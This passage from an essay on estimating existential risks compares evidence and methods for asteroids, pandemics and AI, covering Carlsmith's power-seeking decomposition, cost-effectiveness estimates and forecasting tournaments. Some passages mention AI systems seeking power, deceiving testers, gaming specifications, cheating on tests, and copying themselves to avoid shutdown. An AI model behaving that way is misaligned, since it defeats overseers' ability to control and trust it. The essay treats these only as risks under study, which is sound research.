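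At the other end of the scale, cameras record fireballs, the trails of rocks burning up in the atmosphere. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) uses these recordings to count objects between a few centimetres and a few metres across. Above about two kilograms, each tenfold increase in the minimum mass reduces the number of objects roughly elevenfold. This roughly matches the pattern astronomers get by extending the known asteroid population to smaller sizes, on the theory that small asteroids are fragments of larger ones. So the curve has observations at both ends and a physical explanation for its shape.

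The telescope counts also avoid survivorship bias. A deadly impact would have left no one to study its crater, but the asteroids now in orbit would be there whether or not it had happened. Ćirković and colleagues note that telescope searches have become more important than craters for estimating the danger.

Objects at least 5 kilometres wide strike the Earth about once every six million years, according to the estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected. That is a chance of one in 60,000 per century, which is the upper limit on the risk of extinction from asteroids if smaller impacts can't kill everyone. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that even here nobody can reliably estimate whether people would deflect the asteroid or survive the impact, but either possibility can only lower the risk.

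The same method works badly for terrorism. titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extending this pattern to the whole of humanity gives a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking the result seriously. The pattern holds over three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation extends it over seven more. If attacks became rarer slightly faster at higher death tolls, the answer could be a thousand times smaller, and the rate at which they become rarer with size changed considerably even within the 50 years. Unlike with asteroids, there are no observations near the scale of extinction and no theory implying that the pattern must continue.

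### Three estimates of pandemic risk

Engineered pandemics fall between these cases, because there are data on the early stages of such a disaster but none on the last. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the risk in three ways. They describe the results as first guesses, useful for comparing orders of magnitude.

| Method | Main assumption about extinction | Risk per century |
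|---|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | None; participants estimated it directly | 1 in 50 (engineered pandemics) |
| Accidents and misuse in laboratories | 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics is an existential catastrophe | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Power laws for terrorism and war | 10% of biological attacks or wars that kill over 5 billion people end in extinction | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 |

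The survey took place at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. The median answer for extinction by 2100 was 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one. Nobody had tested the participants' skill at such estimates, and people who attend such a conference may be unusually worried. The survival record offers a partial check on the 0.05% but none on the 2%. Spread evenly over 92 years, 0.05% is about 1 in 180,000 a year, which is below the limit of 1 in 87,000 but nearly five times the limit based on the whole genus.

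The laboratory estimate starts from a detailed risk assessment of research that makes viruses more dangerous. In that assessment, the annual chance that an accident in the United States causes a global pandemic was 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled that to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four, assuming that the US does a quarter of the research. This gives a worldwide annual chance of 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary". The range of their final estimate therefore reflects only uncertainty about laboratories. If the right figure were one in 100, both ends of that range would be a hundred times higher.

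Some evidence bears on that last step. European diseases killed up to 98% of some Native American peoples, and disease probably wiped out a species of rat on Christmas Island. But no known disease combines the highest lethality with the ability to spread everywhere and resist treatment. To cause extinction, a disease would also have to reach remote populations and overcome rare genetic resistance. Extinction from a pandemic therefore looks possible but unlikely, which is consistent with a probability of one in 100 or one in a million.

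Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power-law estimate assumes that a biological or chemical attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times rarer. About 14 attacks in a million would then kill more than five billion people. If there is one attack a year, and an attack on this scale has a 10% chance of leading to extinction, the annual risk is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for wars, which assumes that biological weapons cause a tenth of the very largest wars, gives 0.5 in a million. The result is very sensitive to how quickly attacks become rarer as deaths increase. If a tenfold increase in deaths made attacks four times rarer instead of three, the estimate for terrorism would fall about ninefold. The original terrorism estimate is also more than 20,000 times higher than titotal's when both are expressed per century. The two calculations use different data, since titotal's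 covers all terrorism and most attacks are not biological, but a method that can give such different answers doesn't narrow down the risk much.

Part of the 12,000-fold spread exists because the methods measure different things. The laboratory and power-law estimates assume that the future will resemble the past, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie say these estimates omit the main source of future risk, which is technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. Survey participants could account for this technology, although nobody knows how they did so. A reader who expects biotechnology to change little has some reason to prefer the lower figures, but a reader who expects it to change a great deal can't treat them as an upper limit and has no equally concrete evidence for any particular higher number.

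### Breaking AI risk into steps

AI has no agreed reference class, and smaller accidents are of little help. As titotal notes, extrapolating from the few deaths that AI has caused would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but this would describe existing systems, while the worry is about future ones. The remaining option is to break the catastrophe into steps and look for evidence on each.

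The best-known example is Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It considers one route to catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems whose flawed objectives lead them to seek power. The report divides this route into steps and gives each a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
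|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
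| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. A year later Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith reports that the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind.

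Some critics argue that multiplying the probabilities of many steps biases the answer downwards. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to yield a smaller product. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%. People also find it hard, when estimating a later step, to imagine that the earlier ones have really happened. titotal gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2% by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who gets through several stages has shown unexpected strength, and should be more likely to get through the next.

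Carlsmith acknowledges both problems and adds that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps failed. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. However, an argument with few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers and already knew the first answer when choosing the second set.

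Errors in the steps also accumulate. If each of the six probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and all the errors went the same way, the final estimate would be wrong by a factor of 11. If the errors were independent, the final estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of two or three. But the errors are unlikely to be independent when one person supplies every number, since that person's general optimism or pessimism is likely to affect them all.

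Still, the steps make very low estimates harder to hold without explanation. To get a total of one in a million from six steps, someone must give them an average probability of 10% each, or judge one of them almost impossible. For Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1%, the average is about 32%. A sceptic may have good grounds for such numbers, and may object that the steps are too vague to be given numbers at all. Carlsmith admits they are too imprecise for proper forecasting. But there is evidence about some of the steps.

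### What current AI systems can tell us

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's steps to narrower claims that researchers can test on existing models. One such claim is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. In a literature review, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) report that current systems already show early examples of pursuing something other than what their designers wanted. One form is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its objective in an unintended way. AI systems have also become much better at planning and using tools since Carlsmith wrote, so his first step now looks more probable than the 65% he gave it.

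Such evidence has a limited effect on the product. If the first step were certain, the product would rise from 5% to about 8%, with the other numbers unchanged. If the third were certain, it would rise to about 13%. Making any one step certain would raise the product by at most a factor of 2.5, because none of Carlsmith's probabilities is below 40%. Evidence against a step can have a much larger effect, since a step that proved nearly impossible would bring the product close to zero.

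The other numbers may also change, depending on how people respond to the evidence. Suppose researchers find that a model has deceived its testers. This suggests that safe systems are hard to build, and might raise the probability of the third step from 40% to 60%. But it might also make developers more careful. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning signs before any very damaging failure, and gives this as one reason the fourth step might not happen. If greater care lowered the probability of that step from 65% to 45%, the total would be 5.3%, almost the same as before, but if developers ignored the warning, it would rise by half to nearly 8%.

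Grey and Segerie count a false output as deception only if it conflicts with what the model internally represents, so a wrong or surprising answer isn't enough. Similarly, a model's cheating on a test doesn't establish that it would seek power, or that it could hide this from people looking for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more generally that evidence for one step of a pathway to extinction doesn't automatically support the rest. For example, it is well established that designers make errors in specifying objectives, but that alone doesn't give a probability of extinction.

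The evidence is thinnest for Carlsmith's fifth step, the move from great damage to permanent loss of control. A trillion dollars in damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of ending human power. Extinction is further still. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Tests on present models provide little evidence about whether that could happen.

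### Which hazards does the evidence narrow most?

| Hazard, from best to worst constrained | Main evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids | Telescope counts, fireballs, craters | Whether people could deflect one or survive it |
| Other natural hazards | 200,000 years of survival, other species | How far below about 0.1% per century the risk lies |
| Nuclear war | 81 years without extinction | Any annual risk below about 3%, and whether a war could kill everyone |
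| Engineered pandemics | Laboratory accidents, past attacks and wars | Future technology, and the share of pandemics that would end in extinction |
| AI | Behaviour of current systems | Whether failures would grow into a permanent loss of control |

The order of the bottom three is open to argument. Natural hazards rank high as a group, even though some are poorly understood individually, because humanity's survival so far limits how large their total risk could be. For instance, one estimate is that volcanoes eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material once every 1.1 million years, and another is once every 17,000 years. If the higher frequency is right, such eruptions can't usually be fatal to humanity, or we probably wouldn't have lasted this long.

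Carlsmith's low and high totals for AI differ by a factor of 40, while the estimates for engineered pandemics differ by a factor of 12,000. The narrower range is not enough to rank AI above pandemics, because it shows only how far one person's answer moves when that person varies the inputs. The pandemic range comes from three methods with different data, and a second or third method for AI might well disagree with Carlsmith's as much as the pandemic methods disagree with one another.

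People tend to see the greatest danger in the hazards with the weakest evidence. At the 2008 conference, the median estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics was forty times that for natural ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but say that this judgement relies far more on speculation. This pattern is partly unavoidable, because a long history without catastrophe both provides the evidence and keeps the estimate low.

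## How well can we estimate what an intervention would achieve?

Facts such as the age of our species and the number of large asteroids help us estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but they help little in estimating how much a given sum of money would reduce that likelihood. To measure the reduction, we would have to compare the future with the money to the future without it, and only one of them will happen.

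It would also be hard to tell afterwards whether an intervention had worked. Suppose Greaves and MacAskill are right that AI carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe this century and that $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. Humanity's chance of avoiding such a catastrophe would be 99.9% without the money and 99.901% with it. People looking back a hundred years from now could learn almost nothing about the spending's effect from having survived, because survival was almost as likely without it. Even an experimenter who could rerun the century would need about 80 million worlds with the spending and another 80 million without it to distinguish its effect clearly from chance.

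*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an essay written some years ago for the charity evaluator SoGive and published in 2026, considers possible substitutes for such an experiment. Funders could measure an intermediate result, for example by comparing the later work of people who narrowly won a research fellowship with that of people who narrowly missed one. Few organisations in the field have tried anything similar, and most projects are too small for it. Even a good result would not show how much an additional capable researcher lowers the chance of extinction. Estimates may also count the same benefit several times. If a funder, a researcher and a regulator each claim full credit for a reduction in risk that needed all three, their claims add up to three times the actual reduction.

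It is also easy to mistake a lower estimate of risk for a reduction in risk. In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that the chance of a collision with an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide over the next century was then about one in 1.4 million. It is now about one in 150 million, because astronomers have found nearly all such asteroids and none is heading for us. But the asteroids were already on their courses before the survey began, so it made people safer only by giving them a chance to find a dangerous one in time to do something about it.

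### Four estimates on one scale

Greaves and MacAskill count only that chance. They assume a collision of this size would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that with a warning, people could remove 5% of that risk by deflecting the asteroid or preparing bunkers and food stores. They take both percentages from the researcher Toby Newberry and call them fairly conservative. The survey had cost $71 million by 2012, so each dollar reduced the risk of extinction by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ in absolute terms, or five in a billion billion.

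They make similar estimates for two kinds of spending besides AI safety. One is finding the remaining large asteroids, which would cost up to $1.2 billion. The other is strengthening health systems against pandemics, for which they use Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate that $250 billion would remove at least 1% of the risk of extinction from a pandemic.

| Spending | Baseline risk of catastrophe | Share removed | Cost | Absolute reduction per dollar |
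|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 1 in 15 billion | 5% | $1.2 billion | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Health systems | 1 in 22,000 | 1% | $250 billion | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Past asteroid survey | 1 in 140 million | 5% | $71 million | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| AI safety | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $1 billion | 10⁻¹⁴ |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than three million, but the shares differ only by a factor of five. Nearly all the variation comes from the baseline risks and the costs, for which there is some evidence. The shares are all small round numbers that somebody judged cautious. They may still be right, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if spending $1 billion on AI research and $250 billion on hospitals and laboratories removed the same fraction of the risk each addresses.

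The two asteroid rows also show that an average can mislead. Past searches achieved about 1,700 times as much per dollar as further searches would, because the early searches found most of the asteroids. A donor deciding what to fund next needs the estimate for further searches. AI safety has no comparable record from which to estimate how quickly returns diminish.

Greaves and MacAskill intend their numbers as lower bounds. For health systems, they argue that $250 billion is at the extreme upper end of the expected cost, and that a programme aimed specifically at extinction might do better than one that improves health care in general. But the one-in-22,000 baseline depends on which of the three pandemic risk models one uses. The lowest result gives a reduction of about 7 × 10⁻²⁰ per dollar and the highest gives 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, and both figures still assume that the spending lowers the risk by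 1%.

### Prices people would pay

These estimates often appear beside figures for how much people would pay to reduce existential risk. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, someone asked how much readers would pay to remove a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe. One researcher answered $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. That is a risk reduction of 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹² per dollar. Open Philanthropy once used a figure of $200 trillion per world saved, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ per dollar. The median of six answers collected from forum users and funders was about 2 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar.

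This is twenty times higher than Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety, but the median is a threshold rather than a competing estimate. It is the least a dollar must achieve for the respondent to think it well spent, and someone can set it without knowing whether any project meets it. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* points out that people have also had different questions in mind when setting a threshold. Some ask what it would be worth to save the world, others what would beat spending on global health, and others how cheaply they can buy a reduction. For example, the writer's headphones were worth at least $6,000 in better health and productivity, but it would have been foolish to pay that when excellent ones cost under $500.

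The essay's lowest threshold is an extreme case. The writer divides all the money available to people working on existential risk by the total risk, and gets about $5.4 million for each 0.01 percentage points, or a risk reduction of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per dollar. At that price, the community could just afford to eliminate the risk altogether. The calculation doesn't show whether any intervention could reduce risk at that price.

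The writer also estimates an effect, starting from a guess that the AI safety community has so far lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. Dividing this by rough figures for how many people have worked in the field, for how long and at what salary gives a reduction of between 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per dollar. The low end is eight times Greaves and MacAskill's figure, and the high end is more than 5,000 times their figure. As the writer says, it may be easier to have an intuition about a whole community than about one researcher, but the result still depends on a guess that spans a factor of 200. SoGive thought even the top of that range might be too low.

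### Jones's model of AI spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. Jones counts only people now alive, so his argument doesn't depend on how many people will live in the future.

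To get from there to a budget, Jones needs to know how much risk the money would remove. In the main version of the model, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, which comes at the end of a ten-year period. No amount of spending can touch half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, a second year's GDP half of what then remained, and so on:

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^(years of GDP spent)

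Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

The second "half" in this description is the model's measure of effectiveness, which Jones chose without deriving it from data. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, the best annual budget falls to 7.2% of GDP. If it would remove 80%, the best budget is 12.5%, lower than in the main version because less money is enough. But if spending is a fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the best budget is zero. Under the model's equation, the budget reaches zero when a year's GDP would remove about 15% of the removable risk, so a fairly small change in the assumption, from 20% to 15%, cuts the best budget from 7.2% of GDP to nothing.

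Jones tries to allow for this uncertainty by running the model ten million times with different inputs. The average budget is 8.1% of GDP. The budget is at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These percentages partly reflect how Jones chose the inputs. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP is equally likely to eliminate any share of the removable risk from 0 to 99%, so the share falls below 1% in only about one run in a hundred. Someone who didn't know whether the right share was 10%, 0.1% or 0.001% would choose very different inputs, and the budget would be zero in many more runs.

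Comparing Jones's assumption with the others requires converting it into a reduction in risk per dollar. Gilson (2026) reports that 1% of American GDP is now more than $310 billion. On that basis, each of the first dollars spent in Jones's main version reduces the risk by about 10⁻¹⁶, roughly ninety times less than Greaves and MacAskill suppose. Jones is therefore much more pessimistic about what a dollar achieves, even though he recommends spending trillions and they wanted to show that $1 billion would be well spent.

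There also seems to be a mistake in the March 2025 draft of the model. Spending 15.8% of an $85,000 income for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. A fall in risk of 0.33 percentage points, at $10 million a life, is worth about $33,000, so the programme costs four times what it returns and can't be the best one. The draft appears to compare the benefit with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten. If all ten years count, the first dollar of spending returns about 38 cents to Americans now alive, and the best budget under the main assumptions is zero. But with Greaves and MacAskill's figure, a dollar would return about $34. So Jones, whom Gilson quotes, may still be right that the correct amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", but that depends almost entirely on how effective the first few billion dollars would be.

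Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), assume that spending on AI safety works completely, so they don't have to estimate its effectiveness. They compare a future with dangerous AI to one in which society gives up a fraction of its consumption every year and is certain to avoid disaster. Even with a probability of doom of around 1%, they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But being willing to pay that much for complete safety doesn't show that spending can achieve it, and someone who would pay 10% for certainty might reasonably pay nothing for research that would probably fail.

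### What a reduction is worth when other dangers remain

Even without data on effectiveness, people can work out what their assumptions imply. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad does this for the value of reducing risk, and shows that on simple assumptions, counterintuitively, reducing a risk is not more valuable when the risk is greater.

Suppose every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this century and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

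v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this equals the value of four centuries. At 0.1%, it equals the value of 999.

Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity does survive it, people gain this century, worth *v*, plus the expected value of everything after it, v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to *v*/*r*. The expected gain is therefore

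fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk has a 2% chance of saving humanity, which would gain five centuries on average. Removing a tenth of a 0.2% risk has only a 0.02% chance, but would gain 500 centuries on average. Both have an expected value of a tenth of a century. Even removing this century's entire risk would be worth no more than one century.

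An absolute reduction in risk, as in the per-dollar estimates above, is less valuable when the risk is high. A reduction of 10⁻¹⁴ is worth a hundred times more in a world with a 0.2% risk per century than in one with a 20% risk, because the people it saves can expect a much longer future.

Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions to try to restore the high value of reducing risk. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth has ten times the value of the first, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth half a century rather than a tenth of one. Removing a tenth of the risk in every future century at once would still be worth only five-ninths of a century. Assuming that the danger is temporary makes the greatest difference. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then drops permanently to 0.01%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. But if the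 dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, it is again worth a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

### Three corrections and a reply

In other work, Thorstad applies this kind of reasoning to published estimates and makes two corrections. The first, which Bostrom's calculation also needed, is to count only reductions in the risk that people can influence now, since later generations will control the rest. The second is to include background risk, the danger from everything the spending doesn't address.

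These two corrections greatly raise the cost per year of life in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for health systems. With their power-law estimate of pandemic risk, the $250 billion programme saves a year of life for $18 to $50. If humanity faces a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because humanity would probably soon die out from something else even if it survived a pandemic. If the programme also lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. With both corrections but a total risk of 1% per century, it would be $1,800 to $5,000, still far above the roughly $100 that Thorstad suggests as a benchmark for the best global health charities.

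The third correction concerns population. Longtermists often estimate the number of future people by multiplying the number the Earth could support by the number of centuries it will remain habitable. But the average number of children per woman has fallen from more than five in 1965 to about 2.3. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66. Only 20 to 30 billion more people would then ever be born, even without a catastrophe. That is thousands of times fewer than the hundred trillion in Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate.

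Assumptions about population matter even if humanity spreads through space. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that begins to settle the stars in a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, reducing existential risk beats global health spending if the later risk of extinction is below 0.0135% a year. Thorstad keeps the model but assumes settlers take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on. The threshold then falls almost tenfold, to 0.00145% a year.

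Multiplying the three corrections together would overstate their combined effect. A 20% risk per century already limits the expected future to about 40 billion lives, so accounting for a falling population then lowers the estimate by much less. Each correction lowers an estimate most when applied alone to one that assumes a vast and safe future.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* accepts much of this but denies that it matters. It argues that Thorstad works out what follows if risk stays high, but an expected value has to average over every possibility, including that risk falls almost to zero. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible, and a 10% chance that people who escape one danger survive long enough to reach it. Reducing risk is then a hundredth as valuable as it would be if safety were guaranteed. If the future might contain 10⁵² people, a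 figure the paper takes from the longtermist literature, dividing by a hundred makes no practical difference.

The critic is right that the average must include a 1% chance of a long future, even if that future isn't the most likely one. But how far this restores the case for spending depends on what the spending achieves. If spending on health systems reduces existential risk by 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ per dollar, a 1% chance of a future with a hundred trillion people gives about 0.0002 lives per $100, less than a hundredth of the figure for bednets. For health systems to do better than bednets, the possible future would have to be much larger, which would probably require settling space or creating digital minds.

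The two also disagree about whether lasting safety is likely. Thorstad doubts it because new technology has created most of the present danger, and future technology will be more powerful. Some people hope that humanity will become wise enough to cope, but Thorstad finds this vague. The leaders of a world government, for example, would have at most about twenty times as many people to care about as the leaders of the larger countries have now. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that societies will spend more on safety as they grow richer, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this argument works better for climate change, which consumption causes, than for AI or engineered diseases, which come from technological progress.

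The critic relies mainly on the possibility that very advanced AI could protect humanity from every other danger, which Thorstad sets aside as too large a subject for a paper. Someone who finds this credible has good reason to reject Thorstad's conclusion. But it makes the case for reducing risk depend on further claims about what AI can do, and a reader commenting on the critic's essay points out that those claims will put many people off. The critic also offers the two 10% figures only as illustrations and concedes that any specific probabilities here would be "handwavy".

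### Could safety spending raise the risk?

All these estimates assume that the spending helps, but for some interventions there are specific reasons to doubt it. Technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Thorstad notes that some leading longtermists oppose research on deflection for this reason, since miners and armies would have their own uses for the technology. The natural risk is now so low that even a small risk of misuse could outweigh the benefit. If the chance of a collision with a very large asteroid is one in 150 million per century, a one-in-a-million chance per century that somebody causes a collision would be 150 times greater. Moving an asteroid that big would be extremely difficult, so the true chance may be lower still. The objection also doesn't apply to surveys, which are only used to find asteroids.

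AI safety research faces a similar objection. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* observes that people from the community most worried about AI helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their warnings about how powerful AI could become may have encouraged less careful people to build it. The paper nevertheless counts only the benefits when estimating the community's effect, on the grounds that technical safety research is relatively harmless. Funders could also favour work that is hard to misuse, such as studying how existing systems function internally. Others might reply that AI now gets so much attention that a little more makes no difference. Whether the community did harm in the past depends on whether others would have built the same systems just as soon, which again nobody can observe.

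*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) argues more generally that if AI systems are bound to fail at some point, safety measures may only postpone the failure until the systems are more powerful and can do more damage. If a failure today had a 1% chance of ending humanity and a failure in ten years had a 5% chance, safety work that merely delayed the failure would make extinction five times as likely. To lower the risk, the work would need a more than 80% chance of preventing the failure altogether.

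An obvious answer is that people can also prepare to limit the damage. The paper accepts that this is sometimes worthwhile. If we knew that an AI system was going to infect someone with a deadly virus tomorrow, we should certainly develop a treatment. But it argues that the weaknesses that stop people from making AI safe would also make it harder for them to repair the harm. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that a serious failure is inevitable. Without that premise, the argument shows only that delay has a downside. Delay can also help if people use the time to learn how to build safer systems or better defences.

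A known risk that an intervention will backfire affects an estimate differently from doubt about the size of its benefit. Suppose $1 billion might either remove 1% of the risk from AI or add 1% to it. If the chance that it helps is 55%, the expected reduction is 0.1% of the risk, a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. For the expected reduction to be a thousandth of that certain benefit, the chance of helping would have to be 50.05%, and few people could claim to know that the odds were so finely balanced. If the chance is 45%, the spending is expected to increase the risk by 0.1%. So a critic who can name a specific danger is more likely to show that a donor shouldn't give at all than to show that the benefit is positive but negligible.

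## Why do informed estimates differ by orders of magnitude?

People who have studied the same evidence often give very different probabilities of catastrophe. These estimates are uncertain in the ordinary way if the differences come from how people weigh the evidence, but they begin to look arbitrary if the differences come from the wording of the question or the choice of respondents. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has run several experiments that help distinguish these explanations.

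### The 2022 tournament

The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results Narayanan and Kapoor used in their case against AI risk estimates. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages, starting with private forecasts and then discussing them in teams. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate answers, so they gave cash prizes to the people whose teammates voted their explanations the most useful. They also tested bonuses for people who were persuasive and correctly predicted other participants' forecasts.

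The table gives the median forecasts, including those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% | 6 |
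| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

The institute reports that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The ratio between their estimates is almost the same for both risks, and the ratio matters more for estimates of risk reduction. A programme that would remove 1% of the risk of extinction from AI reduces that risk by eight times as much on the experts' figure as on the superforecasters'.

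Four months of discussion did little to resolve the disagreement. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, gives initial AI medians of 6% for the experts and 0.5% for the superforecasters. The gap in percentage points therefore halved, but the ratio only fell from 12 to 8. Karger doesn't put much weight even on this change, because participants influenced one another and were all following the same news. In some debates, an expert might cite Toby Ord's book on existential risk, a superforecaster might reply that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and neither would change their mind.

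The setting may partly explain the disagreement. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled working in teams of about a dozen, mostly under anonymous usernames, and waiting a week or more for a reply. People who had to listen to each other properly might have agreed.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited two groups of eleven (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, whom the organisers expected to put existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and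 the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's views.

By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited growing government and public attention to AI. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

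Participants also looked for events that might bring the two groups' estimates closer together before 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about what would happen by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then used each participant's answers to calculate their implied probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen. The table shows six of the questions.

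| Event by 2030 | Probability of the event: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Respected AI safety researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
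| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts expect weapons or technologies that could cause extinction | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures don't always fit together exactly. Answering the first question would bring the groups closest together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that it would on average shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The median member of either group would have learned nothing about the risk from the answer to the last question, which people often debate.

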